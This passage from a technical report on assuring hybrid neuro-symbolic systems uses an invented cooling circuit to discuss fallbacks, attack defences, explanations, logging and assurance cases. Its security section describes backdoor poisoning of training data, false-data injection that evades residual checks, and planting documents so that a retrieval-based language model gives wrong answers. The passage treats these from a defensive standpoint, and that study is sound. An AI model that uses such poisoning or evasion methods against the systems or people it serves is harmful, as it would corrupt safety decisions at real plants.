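Refusing a restart is a safe fallback because the heating is already off. Stopping a running plant is riskier. Suppose the invented circuit still has four false trips a year, and each sudden flow of cold emergency water has a 1 in 500 chance of cracking the hot vessel. False trips would then crack a vessel about once in 125 years, which is more often than the rate the owner accepted for wrongly permitted restarts, at most one in 200 years. A gentler fallback could reduce the heating first and open the emergency water only if the temperature kept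 rising, provided the timing calculation shows there is enough time for the extra step.

Some systems can't simply stop. If a collision-avoidance system stops giving advice during an encounter, the aircraft stays on a collision course, so the safety net falls back on the table's advice.

A validated fallback can also fail in a situation unlike those it was designed for. *GURU* gives a simulated example with DAIDALUS, a NASA program that helps aircraft keep clear of other traffic. When the researchers presented pieces of falling space debris to it as traffic, its guidance turned the aircraft but still let debris come closer than the chosen limits. A planner that compared possible turns with the forecast paths of the debris kept the aircraft clear. This is weak evidence for the planner, because it was a single constructed case and the planner was given the debris's exact future paths. But it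 shows that engineers have to test the fallback from the situations in which the guard will hand over control, including those where the learned function has already made the situation worse.

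## Protecting the data, the knowledge and the interfaces from attack

Past failure rates are a poor guide to attacks, because an attacker can choose the most harmful fault, time it and repeat it. Security work therefore starts by identifying what an attacker could reach and change.

The assets to protect in a hybrid system include files that ordinary security tools treat as harmless, such as those containing labelled pictures, the specific heat of water or a restart rule. Thales therefore wants security measures inside the data pipelines as well as around the whole system.

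| Point of entry | Possible effect | Sign | Defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor inputs | Predictions or predicates that don't match the plant | Disagreement with a sensor on a separate line | Independent sensors, authenticated readings |
| Training data | Normal behaviour until a chosen mark appears in the input | Errors that share a visual detail | Second labelling of a sample, signed datasets |
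| Physical parameters | The same kind of error in every prediction | Misses against plant measurements, although training looks normal | Comparison with the approved value |
| Knowledge base | Wrong decisions whenever the altered rule matters | Changed answers to a fixed list of cases | Review by a second person, signed releases |
| Reasoner | Ignored rules, or no answer in time | Disagreement with a second reasoner, timeouts | Approved program version, refusal after a timeout |
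| Interface between network and reasoner | Correct predicates that arrive swapped, late or under another name | Differences between the logs on the two sides | Authenticated, numbered and dated messages |
| Suppliers | Any of the above, already present on delivery | Failed acceptance tests, unexpected file contents | Inventory of sources, the buyer's own tests |

A digital signature is a code computed from a file with a secret key. If the file changes, the code no longer matches. A valid signature therefore shows that the file came from the key's holder and has not changed since it was signed. The content may still be wrong, so it also needs reviews and tests.

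### Whether knowledge makes a network robust

Rules and equations exclude some absurd outputs, and advocates often conclude that they also protect against attack. The systematic review *Neuro-Symbolic methods for Trustworthy AI* (Michel–Delétie and Sarker, 2024) cannot show whether they do, because it left out papers that were mainly about robustness.

Corallo, Conti and colleagues (2026), in *Does Reasoning Mitigate Backdoor Attacks?*, tested the claim directly. In a backdoor attack, someone adds marked examples with false labels to the training data, and the trained network behaves normally until the mark appears. The researchers altered 10 percent of the training records and compared DeepProbLog with plain networks that used the same image-reading layers. The attacker knew nothing about the model and could not change the rules. In the arithmetic tasks, the network read one handwritten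 digit, and the rules added it to or multiplied it by a given number, which the attacker also could not change.

The table shows how often a small patch in the picture turned a correct answer into the one the attacker wanted:

| Task and the attacker's goal | Plain network | DeepProbLog |
|---|---|---|
| Addition, answer 9 | 99.8% | 9.8% |
| Multiplication, answer 0 | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| Multiplication, answer 13 | 59.9% | 0% |
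| Matching clothes, answer "bag" | 99.9% | 81.6% |
| Driving, "forward" | 97.9% | 97.3% |
| Driving, "forward" and "stop" together | 99.7% | 0% |
| Addition, any wrong answer | 98.4% | 92.6% |
| Driving, any wrong answer | 94.6% | 95.7% |

On unmarked pictures, both kinds of model stayed about 98 percent accurate in arithmetic and 83 percent in driving, so an ordinary test would not have revealed the attack.

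The rules explain the pattern. If the patch always makes the network read a 4, the sum is 9 only when the given number is 5, which happens in about one case in ten. But a digit misread as 0 makes every product 0, and no two digits multiply to 13. Corallo and colleagues call this share the reachability of a target:

reachability = largest share of cases in which one fixed misreading leads, through the rules, to the attacker's target

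Engineers can calculate it before training. It limits the attacker's success only if the mark always causes the same misreading.

DeepProbLog's network had still learned to recognise the patch, and this was visible in its internal representation even when only 1 percent of the records were altered. When the mark was instead a slight warping of the whole picture, attacks meant to produce any wrong sum succeeded more often against DeepProbLog (86.4 percent) than against the plain network (55.6 percent).

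In the invented cooling circuit, the attacker wants the rules to permit a restart. A mark that makes the image network report valve A as open and valve B as closed achieves this whenever the predicted temperature is low enough, so the reachability is close to 100 percent. If separate cameras and networks read the two valves and the attacker can affect only the reading for valve A, the rules still refuse a restart while valve B is open. Rules seem to help mainly when some of their inputs are outside the attacker's control.

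#### The physical side

Evidence on physical hybrids is less direct. Roy, Kobayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerabilities in Neural Operator Digital Twins*, attacked four learned surrogates of a heat exchanger for nuclear use. The surrogates learned from simulations, with no penalty for violating the equations. Their error on clean data was about 1.5 percent. The attacker knew the sensors' ranges and could query the models but had no access to their internals. In the worst cases, altering at most 10 of the 102 inputs, each to a value well within its normal range, moved the predictions by 37 to 63 percent. Altering a single input moved them by more than 30 percent in 9 to 25 percent of the cases, depending on the model, and never by more than 40 percent.

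These percentages compare the predictions before and after the attack, so they may overstate the surrogates' error. The attacker could change the inlet velocity to any value between 4.25 and 4.77 metres per second. Pressure losses in such a channel rise roughly with the square of the velocity, so an exact simulation given the same false reading could also shift its pressures by up to 26 percent. *Beyond Uniform Sampling* (2026) argues that a physics solver would stay close to its original answer while the surrogate diverges. This is true for small enough changes, but separating the surrogate's error from a correct response to a false reading would require running the solver on the altered inputs.

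The worst attacks were also easier to detect than the paper's abstract suggests. All successful attacks that altered one input passed a standard check for unusual outputs, but at most 28 percent of those that altered three or more did.

*Learning Without Adversarial Training* (Falas, Asprou and colleagues, 2026) describes a network that estimates voltages and phase angles in a standard 118-node test grid and was trained with a penalty for violating the grid's physical equations. The attacker knew the grid's physical model. Adjusting the weight of the penalty continuously during training, instead of keeping it fixed, reduced the average error under attack by 55 percent, from 0.0120 to 0.0054. Every model in the comparison used the penalty, and the paper gives no errors for clean data, so the result shows that the weighting matters but not whether the physics itself helps. The attacker also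 designed the false readings against the grid's equations, not against the network. Because those readings fit another possible state of the grid, the equations alone could hardly have corrected the estimate. Much of the correction probably came from what the network had learned about normal operation.

### False readings that satisfy the equations

The limit behind this last result is older than learned estimators. Grid operators cannot measure everything, so they calculate the state of the grid from many meter readings. In a simplified linear model, the readings z depend on the state x as

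z = Hx + noise

where H contains the layout of the grid and the properties of its lines. A program finds the estimate x̂ that fits the readings best and then calculates the residual, z − Hx̂. A large residual indicates a faulty meter.

Liu, Ning and Reiter (2009), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, showed that this check has a blind spot. Suppose the false data added to the readings have the form Hc, where c is any change of state. The estimate then moves from x̂ to x̂ + c, and the residual becomes

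(z + Hc) − H(x̂ + c) = z − Hx̂

which is what it was before. The check establishes that some state of the grid could have produced the readings. It cannot establish that the grid is in that state, and lowering the alarm threshold does not help, because the attack adds nothing to the residual.

In the invented cooling circuit, an attacker who falsified both the flow and outlet temperature readings could make them fit the heat balance and its correction perfectly, even if the true flow had halved. Only a measurement the attacker cannot alter, such as one from a thermometer wired directly to the guard, would show that the readings were false.

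The original attack required knowledge of the grid's layout and parameters. *Cyber-physical attack detection approaches in the wide-area measurement system* (2026) cites later versions that need little or none, so keeping these details secret is a weak defence. It also reports that attackers who rely on the linear model are more likely to trigger the check. This offers limited protection, because *Moving Target Defense Against Adversarial False Data Injection Attacks In Power Grids* (2025) gives the corresponding form of an undetectable attack for the full nonlinear equations.

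#### Defences and what they cost

One defence is to protect enough readings to determine the whole state. If the attacker cannot change certain readings, Hc must be zero for all of them. When these readings determine the whole state, only c = 0 meets this condition, so no hidden attack remains. This requires protecting at least as many readings as there are unknowns. In the linear model of a grid with 118 nodes, the minimum is 117 readings, each with its own protected meter and data line. Protecting fewer still rules out some false states, so an operator with a small budget can start with the readings that affect the most dangerous decisions.

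A moving-target defence changes the physical system instead. The operator varies the electrical properties of some lines, so an attacker who uses the old H produces readings that no longer fit. This needs adjustable equipment on the lines, and each change can move the grid away from the operator's preferred settings. Sun, Esnaola and Poor (2024), in *Stealth Attacks Against Moving Target Defense for Smart Grid*, proved that an attacker who knows which lines the operator varies, but not their new values, can sometimes still mount a hidden attack. They also give a condition on the choice of lines that is sufficient to rule out such attacks.

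*ROAM* (2026) remaps the measurement data according to a shared secret. This protects the data only if nobody compromises the channel used to share the secret or tampers with the sensors. The paper also points out that operating limits restrict how far an attacker can move the readings in one step, so reaching a dangerous state takes several steps, which gives the defence time to react.

Access control, surveillance and network segmentation reduce the chance that an attacker can falsify readings. *Resilience of IEC 61850 Sampled Values-Based Protection Systems* (2026) recommends combining them with detection, because coordinated false data that are consistent with the physics make detectors' assumptions less reliable.

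### Altered parameters, rules and documents

An attacker can corrupt a hybrid system by changing its physical model, without falsifying any readings. In *Silent Failures in Physics-Informed Neural Networks*, McShannon and Dietrich (2026) altered one parameter before training. In their clearest case, a fluid circulating in a box under a moving lid, they doubled the Reynolds number (the ratio of inertial to viscous forces) from 400 to 800. The network trained with the wrong value had a training loss of 0.0071, lower than the 0.0088 of the network trained with the correct value, even though their solutions differed by 71 percent.

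Part of that difference probably comes from unstable training. Changing the parameter by only 5 percent gave a difference of 32 percent, and even networks trained with identical parameters disagreed strongly. For another equation, tripling the parameter changed the solution by only 8 percent. The main finding still holds, because the loss measures how well the network satisfies whatever equation it is given. McShannon and Dietrich stress that a simple configuration error can cause the same failure without an attacker.

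They tried six ways to detect the change, including comparisons between several networks, and none worked reliably in every case. A seventh method, which calculated the finished network's residual for 31 values of the parameter and looked for the lowest, worked better. The lowest residual fell between 100 and 105 for networks trained at 100, and between 145 and 155 for those trained at 150. This method takes no retraining, but the tester has to know which parameter to vary and needs the approved value from a source that the attacker could not alter. The 25 percent tolerance suggested in the paper would also let smaller changes pass.

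#### One rule and one record

If someone changes the specific heat in the invented circuit from 4.2 to 5.0, the calculated warming at a flow of 5 kilograms per second falls from 20 °C to 420 / (5 × 5.0) = 16.8 °C, so every prediction at that flow is 3.2 °C lower. At 3 kilograms per second, the drop is 5.3 °C. Both errors exceed the 2.5 °C that the requirements allow. A false training record has far less influence, because training fits many records together. If one of 1,000 comparable records is wrong by 10 °C, their average changes by 0.01 °C.

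Like a changed specific heat, a changed rule affects every later decision. An attacker might, for example, delete the condition that valve B must be closed before a restart. If this is the only unmet condition in 1 of 100 requests, the plant would wrongly permit a restart about once every two years, although its owner accepted at most one in 200 years.

A single record can matter if it is the only one of its kind, such as the only night picture of a valve. An altered rule is also easier to find than a backdoor in a network. Anyone who runs the 27 combinations will see the deleted condition at once, whereas a network with a backdoor can pass every test that lacks the mark. The list of correct answers has to be kept where the attacker cannot edit it, or the attacker can change the test to match the altered rule.

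#### Knowledge graphs and retrieved documents

A knowledge graph stores facts as links between things, such as that valve B connects the inlet to the outlet. A false link affects every conclusion that depends on it, including conclusions about parts of the plant that the link does not mention. Deleting a link can be just as harmful. If the reasoner finds bypass routes from a map of the pipes and treats missing facts as false, deleting valve B's link removes all routes through that valve. Signing each fact separately would not reveal the deletion, because the remaining signatures would still be valid, so the signature has to cover the complete release of the graph.

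When a language model looks up documents and bases its answers on them, an attacker can influence those answers by adding a document to the collection, without touching the model. The attack's success depends on how often the system retrieves the document and how often the answer then changes. In a hypothetical test of 100 questions, if the system retrieves a planted document for 80 and answers 60 of those wrongly, the attack succeeds on 60 percent of the questions. The proportion of false documents in the collection is a poor measure of the risk, because five among a million can matter a great deal if all five appear at the top of the results for a question about valve B. Developers should measure both frequencies on an isolated copy of the system, and let the restart rules use only facts that a person has approved.

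### Components from suppliers

Few plant owners build every component themselves. An image network may start from a public pretrained model, an outside firm may label the pictures, and the reasoner usually comes as a software library. Corallo and colleagues modelled an attack by such a firm, which supplies the data and alters records before delivery but has no influence on training. McShannon and Dietrich warn that physics-informed networks are beginning to circulate through public repositories, and that a buyer has to trust the equations and parameters they contain.

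An inventory should list the source, version and fingerprint of every component. A fingerprint is a short code calculated from a file's contents. It must reach the buyer by a different route from the file, because someone who can replace a file on a server can often replace the fingerprint stored beside it. A matching fingerprint shows that the file was not swapped on its way to the buyer, but it does not rule out flaws that the supplier introduced.

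Buyers can check outside labels by having their own staff relabel a random sample. If 10 percent of the labels are false, a sample of 50 pictures has a 99.5 percent chance of including at least one false label (1 − 0.9⁵⁰). If only 1 percent are false, a sample of 50 will include none of them about 60 percent of the time, and the buyer needs 299 pictures for a 95 percent chance of finding one. Relabelling cannot detect attacks that alter only the pictures and leave the labels correct. For safety-critical predicates, pictures taken and labelled by the plant's own technicians are therefore better, as the earlier proposal for valves C and D requires.

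### The order of defensive work

Signing and reviewing changes to the knowledge should come first, because this takes little effort and protects the items with the widest effect. The target machine should load a release only if its signature matches, and the signature should cover the rules, parameters, networks and software together. This adds a security check to the version control described earlier.

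Duties should also be separated, because a signature gives no protection if one stolen account can write, approve and sign a rule. The person who edits the rules should have no write access to the list of correct answers. Small plants may find this slow when a change is urgent. They could let one engineer make changes that only add refusals, and require a second signature for any change that could permit more restarts.

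Independent sensors take longer and cost more. Using different makes of meter helps guard against accidental faults, but it is not enough to stop an attack. If two different flow meters send their readings through the same unprotected computer, an attacker can falsify both there. The guard's own thermometer should be the first sensor to get a separate line.

Tests with informed attackers are worth paying for only after the known gaps have been closed, because the attackers would otherwise spend their time demonstrating them. The testers should receive the rules, the physical model and the network, and work on an isolated copy of the system. Testing with random disturbances is not enough. Roy and colleagues found that deliberate changes to three inputs moved one surrogate's prediction by more than 30 percent in 94.5 percent of cases, while random changes within the same limits did so in 1.0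 percent. Developers can also use such attacks in training. *StablePDENet* (2026) does this by searching for the input changes that make a physics-informed surrogate violate its equations as much as possible. The final test should then use a different search method, or it will mainly confirm that the network resists the attacks it trained on. For rules, the testers can calculate the reachability of each dangerous decision and concentrate on the decisions with the highest values.

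The rollback plan sets out how the plant recovers after a successful attack. If the plant issues a release every month and might take six months to discover a manipulation, it has to keep at least seven earlier releases to be sure of having a clean one. It must restore the heat balance and the correction network as a matching pair, and check the old release against later safety changes. For example, a release from before the vessel's limit fell to 85 °C would bring back the guard setting of 90 °C. If the manipulation was in the training data, older networks may be affected too, and the plant has to retrain from records it can still trust. Until then, operators can keep the automatic restart function switched off and check the valves by hand. They should practise this in advance.

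## Explaining outputs to operators, engineers and investigators

Before a plant can recover from a manipulation, someone has to find out which of the system's decisions were wrong and why. When the system refuses a restart, operators ask whether that one decision was wrong and why the system made it. They need an answer within seconds, whereas an investigator may spend months on a single decision.

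### Who needs what

EASA distinguishes operational explainability, for people using a system while it runs, from development and post-operations explainability, for engineers, certification authorities and safety investigators. An operator of the invented cooling circuit might see this message: "Restart refused. The camera reading for valve B is 'open'. Check valve B by hand." The message gives the failed condition, the source of the information and the next step. The network's internal calculations would not help the operator at that point.

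An engineer might want to know whether the image network responds to the handle of valve B or to the red tag that fitters hang on it whenever they open the valve. Testing the network on pictures of closed valves with tags would show which. EASA wants explanations for engineers to strengthen the link between inputs and outputs, reveal remaining bias and help rule out unintended behaviour. Relying on the tag instead of the valve would be a clear case of unintended behaviour.

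When the explanation should appear also depends on the situation. When the guard trips at 90 °C, the water may be warming by 0.2 °C per second, and reading an explanation before the emergency valve opens helps nobody. EASA accepts that in such cases the explanation can follow the action. A restart is rarely urgent, so the explanation should appear before the operator acts. EASA also warns that long explanations take up attention, which is a reason to show a short message and offer more detail on request.

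An explanation should sometimes reduce the operator's trust. For example, if the system reports that it cannot read valve B because the lens is wet, the operator should trust that picture less.

### What a rule trace leaves out

Advocates often claim that hybrids are self-explanatory, but this is true only of the symbolic reasoner. Michel–Delétie and Sarker, for instance, describe symbolic systems as generally "more self-explanatory" than neural ones. A rule trace lists the predicates and rules that led to a decision, so anyone can follow it from "valve B is open" to "restart refused". The trace starts with the predicates, however, so it doesn't show why the neural network reported them.

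D'Elia (2025), in *Interpretable Neural System Dynamics*, a doctoral research proposal, distinguishes semantic opacity, where people cannot tell what a model's internal representations stand for, from mechanistic opacity, where they cannot tell how its parts interact to produce the output. D'Elia argues that removing one kind achieves little while the other remains. In the cooling circuit, the rules have a transparent mechanism and the predicates have clear names, but the names don't show what the network responds to. The trace looks the same whether the network reads the handle, reads the tag or has learned a reasoning shortcut.

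Similarly, an explanation of a predicted temperature can break it down correctly without showing the physical cause of every part. The system can correctly split a prediction of 62 °C into 40 °C at the inlet, 20 °C from the heat balance and 2 °C from the correction network. The display should label the last 2 °C "learned correction" rather than "heat from the pump", because the network could have learned the same correction from a faulty thermometer's readings.

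Michel–Delétie and Sarker found 54 papers from 2021 and 2022 that used neuro-symbolic methods mainly to make AI more trustworthy, and all but two dealt with interpretability. Sixteen of the 54 learned rules or decision trees. Among the rest, 24 built the explanation into the model and 8 added it afterwards. The counts show what researchers were working on, but they are weak evidence that the explanations work, because researchers generally assess interpretability themselves, according to the review.

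### Measuring whether an explanation is faithful

An explanation is faithful if it names what made the system produce its output, whether or not the explanation is convincing or the output is right. For example, "refused because the network read valve B as open" can be faithful even when valve B is closed. "Refused because valve B is open" would then be false, so the operator's message above refers to the camera reading.

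EASA calls the corresponding property "validity" and asks applicants to ensure it for every output relevant to the user's task. Its concept paper describes ways to make explanations understandable, relevant and timely, but none to make them valid, so the developer has to choose a measure.

The most direct one is the intervention from the first section, in which a tester closes valve B and checks that the answer changes. The tester should also change things the explanation does not mention, which should leave the output as it was. Both tests need to take place at the plant, because typing new predicates into the reasoner tests only the last part of the chain. The table shows hypothetical results for refusals that cite valve B alone, with 100 trials of each intervention:

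| Intervention | Expected answer | Trials with that answer |
|---|---|---|
| Enter "valve B closed" directly into the reasoner | Restart permitted | 100 |
| Close valve B but leave the tag on it | Restart permitted | 81 |
| Leave valve B open but remove the tag | Restart refused | 88 |
| Leave valve B open and change the light within the ODD | Restart refused | 99 |

The rule trace passes every time, but the whole chain does not. In 12 trials, removing a tag was enough to get a restart with the bypass open. Reporting only the 92 percent average across all four rows would hide these failures, so the developer should report each intervention separately.

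Methods that inspect only the network could miss the problem. EASA mentions saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most influenced the output. Because the tag hangs on the handle, a map would highlight much the same spot in either case.

The same test applies to temperature explanations. Suppose the system's prediction rises from 62 to 75 °C, and the system attributes the rise to a drop in flow from 5 to 3 kilograms per second. Restoring the flow while keeping the other inputs fixed should bring the prediction back to 62 °C. If it only falls to 66 °C, something else contributed the remaining 4 °C.

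### When a physical parameter loses its meaning

Engineers value physical hybrids partly because the parameters seem to mean something. A heat-loss coefficient, for example, could reveal that a vessel's insulation is deteriorating. Suppose the heating and the pump of the invented circuit are off, and the water slowly cools towards the room's 20 °C. If d is the difference between the water and the room, the model is

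change in temperature per hour = −k × d + learned correction

In the records, the water cools by 0.010 × d per hour. A coefficient k of 0.010 with no correction fits them perfectly, but so does a k of 0.006 with a correction of −0.004 × d. Both versions predict that water at 60 °C will initially cool by 0.4 °C per hour, and they agree at every other temperature, so collecting more cooling records would not help an investigator tell which is right. Statisticians call k unidentifiable because the data do not determine its value.

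The two models predict equally well until someone uses k for another purpose. Suppose the owner improves the insulation so that the vessel loses heat half as fast, and an engineer halves k to match. The model without a correction gives the right rate, 0.005 × d. The model with the correction gives 0.003 × d plus the unchanged correction of 0.004 × d, or 0.007 × d, which is 40 percent too fast.

APHYNITY, a training method by Yin and colleagues, addresses this by minimizing the learned correction while still requiring the model to fit the data. The physical equation then accounts for as much of the data as possible, and the network supplies only the remainder. In the example, the smallest correction is zero, so the fitted value of k is 0.010.

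However, the smallest correction need not be the true one. If the insulation's real coefficient is 0.006 and a metal bracket carries off another 0.004 × d, the method still returns 0.010, which wrongly includes the bracket's losses in the insulation's coefficient. The result can also depend on which data the plant has. Suppose the extra loss comes from evaporation instead and equals 0.0001 × d². Minimizing the correction's average square gives a k of 0.009 if the records are spread evenly over differences from 0 to 40 °C, but 0.0075 if they are spread evenly from 0 to 20 °C. A plant that retrained its model after its temperature differences widened might therefore conclude that the insulation had deteriorated when it had not changed.

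Some values cannot be separated, whatever the size of the correction. For example, the coefficient k is the heat lost per degree divided by the heat capacity of the water, so doubling both leaves k unchanged. It is safer to measure the important parameter separately, such as with a heat-flow sensor on the insulation, and to fix its value before training the network.

### A turbofan model with readable intermediate results

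Henry, Dogga and colleagues (2026), in *An Interpretable Fuzzy Tree for Turbofan Remaining Useful Life*, also fixed the intermediate quantities first. Their model estimates how many more flights, or cycles, a jet engine can make before it fails. It learns its rules from data and arranges them according to the structure of the engine, so it is a useful test of the drawbacks of readable intermediate results and their value to an auditor, even though it contains no neural network. The data came from simulations of 99 engines, with 13 sensor readings averaged over the cruise phase of each flight.

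Small sets of rules first estimate ten health values, such as the efficiency of the high-pressure compressor, using three sensors for each. A fixed formula turns these values into a damage score between 0 and 1 for each of five components. Further rules combine the scores for each of the engine's two shafts and then convert the result into remaining life. The researchers fitted the health rules to the simulator's true health values and froze those rules before training the rest, so that training to predict remaining life accurately could not change what the health values meant.

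The rules are fuzzy, so a reading can count as partly "medium" and partly "high". As many as eight rules can therefore contribute to one health estimate, each with its own weight. An auditor has to follow a weighted average, which is harder than reading a single rule but still possible by hand.

Henry and colleagues compare the error, as a root mean square, with published results for less transparent models:

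| Model and test | Parameters | Error in cycles |
|---|---|---|
| Fuzzy tree, all kinds of fault | 333 | 11.51 |
| Fuzzy tree, engines with several faults | 333 | 8.44 |
| Small neural network | 10,631 | 8.20 |
| Deep Gaussian process | 169,401 | 7.31 |
| Convolutional network | 1,030,000 | 12.5 |
| Larger convolutional network | 4,089,465 | 6.24 |

The comparison is not meant as a ranking, because the studies differ in their engines, inputs and other details. The remaining life that the model had to predict was also capped, which lowers its error relative to studies without a cap. The closest comparison is between the small neural network and the fuzzy tree tested on all faults, where the tree's error is 40 percent higher.

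One test in the study measures part of the accuracy lost by keeping the model readable. When the researchers replaced the fixed damage formula with one trained to predict remaining life, the average error on engines with several faults fell from 8.07 to 6.78 cycles, a difference they summarise as about 1.3 cycles. Their more careful comparison, which matches results on the same engines, gives a difference of 2.14 cycles, with a 95 percent interval from 1.13 to 3.34. The more accurate version still produces damage scores, but training may have changed them into whatever values best predict remaining life.

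With the frozen version, an auditor can compare each health estimate with the simulator's value and trace how the estimate affects the final answer. The design also ensures that a higher damage estimate never increases the predicted life, and that an estimate of full damage reduces it to zero. Neither property helps when the model fails to detect a fault. The rules are simple enough for a solver to check such properties formally, but Henry and colleagues have not done so.

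The diagnostic layer also has gaps. Three of the ten health values met the researchers' standard clearly and three only marginally. For the other four, which belong to the fan and the low-pressure compressor, none of the 286 possible sets of three sensors was good enough. When the researchers excluded all engines with an isolated fan fault from training and tested the model on them, its error rose to 19.59 cycles and it overestimated their remaining life. Henry and colleagues consider this failure legible because the damage score stops rising while the true remaining life continues to fall. But in service nobody knows the true remaining life, and a score that stops rising halfway looks like moderate damage. Each estimate shown to mechanics would need to list the components that the model cannot diagnose.

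### What explanations do to people's decisions

A faithful explanation can still lead to worse decisions. Michel–Delétie and Sarker cite research in which explanations helped novices work with AI but did not necessarily help experts, and a study in which people who saw explanations decided faster but less accurately. They also cite warnings that people may over-rely on AI, accepting an output without checking it properly because it came with an explanation, even one of little use.

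*Neurosymbolic Human-AI Collaboration* (Scaraggi, Passarella and Conti, 2026) argues that symbols could give people and machines a common vocabulary. It also cites an analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, which it says covered 370 experiments. On average, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone, and losses were more likely in decision tasks than in creative ones. Some medical results are more encouraging. In one study of pneumonia on chest X-rays, an AI model that passed its uncertain cases to a group of radiologists did better than either alone. How people and AI divide the work may therefore matter as much as the explanation.

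These findings come from other tasks, so plant owners should test their own operators. The requirement in the first section, that 19 of 20 operators name the failed condition within 30 seconds, measures only whether they understand the message. An operator can pass that test and still accept a wrong decision. The trial must therefore include wrong outputs, at a much higher rate than in practice so that operators encounter some.

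Suppose 24 operators each judge 40 simulated restart requests, and the system is wrong in 8 of the 40. Half the operators see only the decision, and the other half also see the rule trace. The results are invented:

| | Decision only | Decision and rule trace |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs that operators rejected | 60 of 96 | 42 of 96 |
| Correct outputs that operators accepted | 346 of 384 | 373 of 384 |
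| All correct judgements | 406 of 480 | 415 of 480 |

With the trace, overall accuracy rises from 85 to 86 percent, but operators catch only 44 percent of the system's errors, down from 63 percent. Errors are much rarer in real operation, so overall accuracy would make the trace look even better there. The figures are less certain than 96 wrong outputs per group might suggest, because they come from only 12 people, each with their own habits.

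Wrong permissions need the most attention in such a trial. When the system refuses because it has misread valve B, the operator checks the valve and soon finds the mistake, but when it wrongly gives permission and shows three satisfied conditions, nobody has a reason to check. Showing the two camera pictures beside the predicates might help, since the operator could compare each reading with its source. The plant could also ask operators to record their own reading of the valves before they see the system's. Scaraggi and colleagues describe a study of diagnosis with a language model in which some physicians worked in this order. Either change could slow operators down without improving their judgement, so it should go through the same trial.

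### What to log

If an accident does happen, the investigator depends on what the system recorded. EASA names three uses for such records: the user's own safety monitoring, the developer's continuing assessment of the system, and official accident investigation, which aims to prevent further accidents and not to assign blame. Investigators need enough data to reconstruct the sequence of inputs and outputs and the interactions between system and user. EASA wrote this guidance for machine learning, so it does not list the intermediate results of a hybrid. For the cooling circuit, the log of each restart request could contain:

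| Record | What an investigator can learn from it |
|---|---|
| Original pictures and sensor readings, with times | Whether the inputs matched the plant |
| The network's scores and the resulting predicates | Whether a valve reading was clear or close to the threshold |
| Heat balance and learned correction, separately | Which part made a prediction too low |
| Result of each rule condition | Which condition decided the outcome |
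| Version of the complete release | Which rules, parameters and networks were in force |
| All checks by the guard, including those that passed | Whether any sign of trouble was available |
| Message on the screen and the operator's actions | What the operator knew and did |
| Measurements that the system did not use | Whether the instruments it did use were right |

The last row is easy to omit because those measurements played no part in the decision. In the first section's flow-meter failure, a log of the final prediction alone would show an unremarkable 65 °C. With separate entries for the heat balance (60 °C) and the network's correction (5 °C), the investigator would see that the network had reached its limit and might suspect that a larger correction was needed. Only an independent record, such as the power drawn by the pump, could point to the flow meter.

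All log entries need timestamps from the same clock. Suppose the camera takes its picture at 10:02:10, a fitter opens valve B at 10:02:30 and the system permits a restart at 10:02:40. The network read the picture correctly, but the picture was out of date because the fitter had since opened the valve. If the camera's clock ran 30 seconds fast, the log would put the picture after the fitter's action, and the investigator would wrongly blame the network.

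The recordings take up so little storage that no data needs to be left out to save space. With 50 requests a year and two 5-megabyte pictures per request, the pictures take up 500 megabytes a year. Recording ten 8-byte sensor values every second adds about 2.5 gigabytes a year. EASA often prefers a dedicated recorder to one inside the AI system, and wants recording to start by the time the system starts and continue for as long as it operates. The recorder should keep its data without power, and the developer should supply the tools and documentation investigators need to read the data.

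Engineers can test the log by feeding the recorded inputs into the archived release and checking that it produces the same scores, predicates, prediction and decision, apart from rounding. If the results differ, the log is incomplete, someone has altered it, or the plant was running a different release from the one on record. Replaying a few ordinary decisions every month would reveal these problems while the people who can fix them still remember what happened.

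## Assembling the evidence and judging whether it suffices

By the time a plant owner asks for approval, the engineers have test reports, proofs, review records and logs, most of which cover only one component each. An assurance case connects this evidence to the approval decision. The engineers start with a top claim about the whole system and break it into narrower claims, until a test, a proof or an inspection can support each one directly. Under each claim, they list the assumptions its evidence depends on. A hybrid needs separate claims for the learned part, the knowledge, the interface and the guard, because any of them can fail while the others work.

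### A case for the cooling circuit

For the invented circuit, the top claim could be that the restart function is acceptably safe for restarts after a shutdown, except the first one after work on the pipes. "Acceptably safe" here means that the system wrongly permits at most 1 in 10,000 requests and that the water does not boil if the cooling fails later.

| Part | Claim | Evidence | Assumption |
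|---|---|---|---|
| Learned part | The image network misses at most 1 in 400 wrongly set valves, and the corrected prediction is at most 2.5 °C too low in 499 of 500 cases near the limit | Tests on new pictures and plant records | Valves are wrongly set in at most 1 of 50 requests |
| Knowledge | The rules permit a restart in only one of 27 combinations, and the heat balance fits this coolant | Complete test of the rules, laboratory sample of the coolant | The plant has no third valve and no antifreeze |
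| Interface | The system refuses 99 of 100 restarts when the flow reading is more than 5 percent wrong | Simulated meter faults in the complete chain | The check against pump power does not share the meter's fault |
| Guard | The trip keeps the water below boiling | Trip tests, measured opening time of the emergency valve | The guard's thermometer works and has its own line |

The guard supports only the claim about boiling. It trips too late to protect the seals, so it can't count towards meeting the limit of 1 in 10,000. Counting it anyway is an easy mistake when the evidence is a stack of separate reports.

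Someone must also justify the step from the narrower claims to the top one. The engineers divided the permitted failures among misread valves, low predictions and unnoticed flow errors. This works only if the list of causes is complete, but it omits outdated pictures. In the previous section's example, the camera took its picture before a fitter opened valve B. Every component met its claim, yet the system permitted a restart with the bypass open. The engineers could require a new picture immediately before every restart, but they would still have to estimate how often a valve moves between the picture and the restart.

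Evidence can also exist without being sufficient. Zietsman (2026), in *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness*, finds this distinction in DO-178C, the standard for aircraft software. Evidence has to support the objective it is cited for, agree with the other records and pass review by someone who did not produce it. An accuracy of 98 percent on all valve pictures fails the first condition, because the claim concerns wrongly set valves. Zietsman also describes the aviation rule that an applicant who reuses an approved software tool in a new environment has to show that the new environment is equivalent. The paper mainly promotes Zietsman's own framework for documents that govern AI, but both rules suit an assurance case. Each assumption in the table needs an owner who withdraws the claim and starts the re-verification described earlier when the assumption stops being true.

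### Why a score is a poor substitute

Some organisations prefer to score a system's trustworthiness. Confiance.ai, a French research programme, proposes a four-step method, which Mattioli, Sohier and colleagues describe in *Towards a holistic approach for AI trustworthiness assessment*. Stakeholders first arrange the attributes of trustworthiness in a tree, with branches for technology, interaction with people, ethics, and intermediaries such as certification bodies. They then choose an indicator for each attribute, convert every indicator to a scale from 0 (attribute absent) to 1 (fully satisfied), and combine the results.

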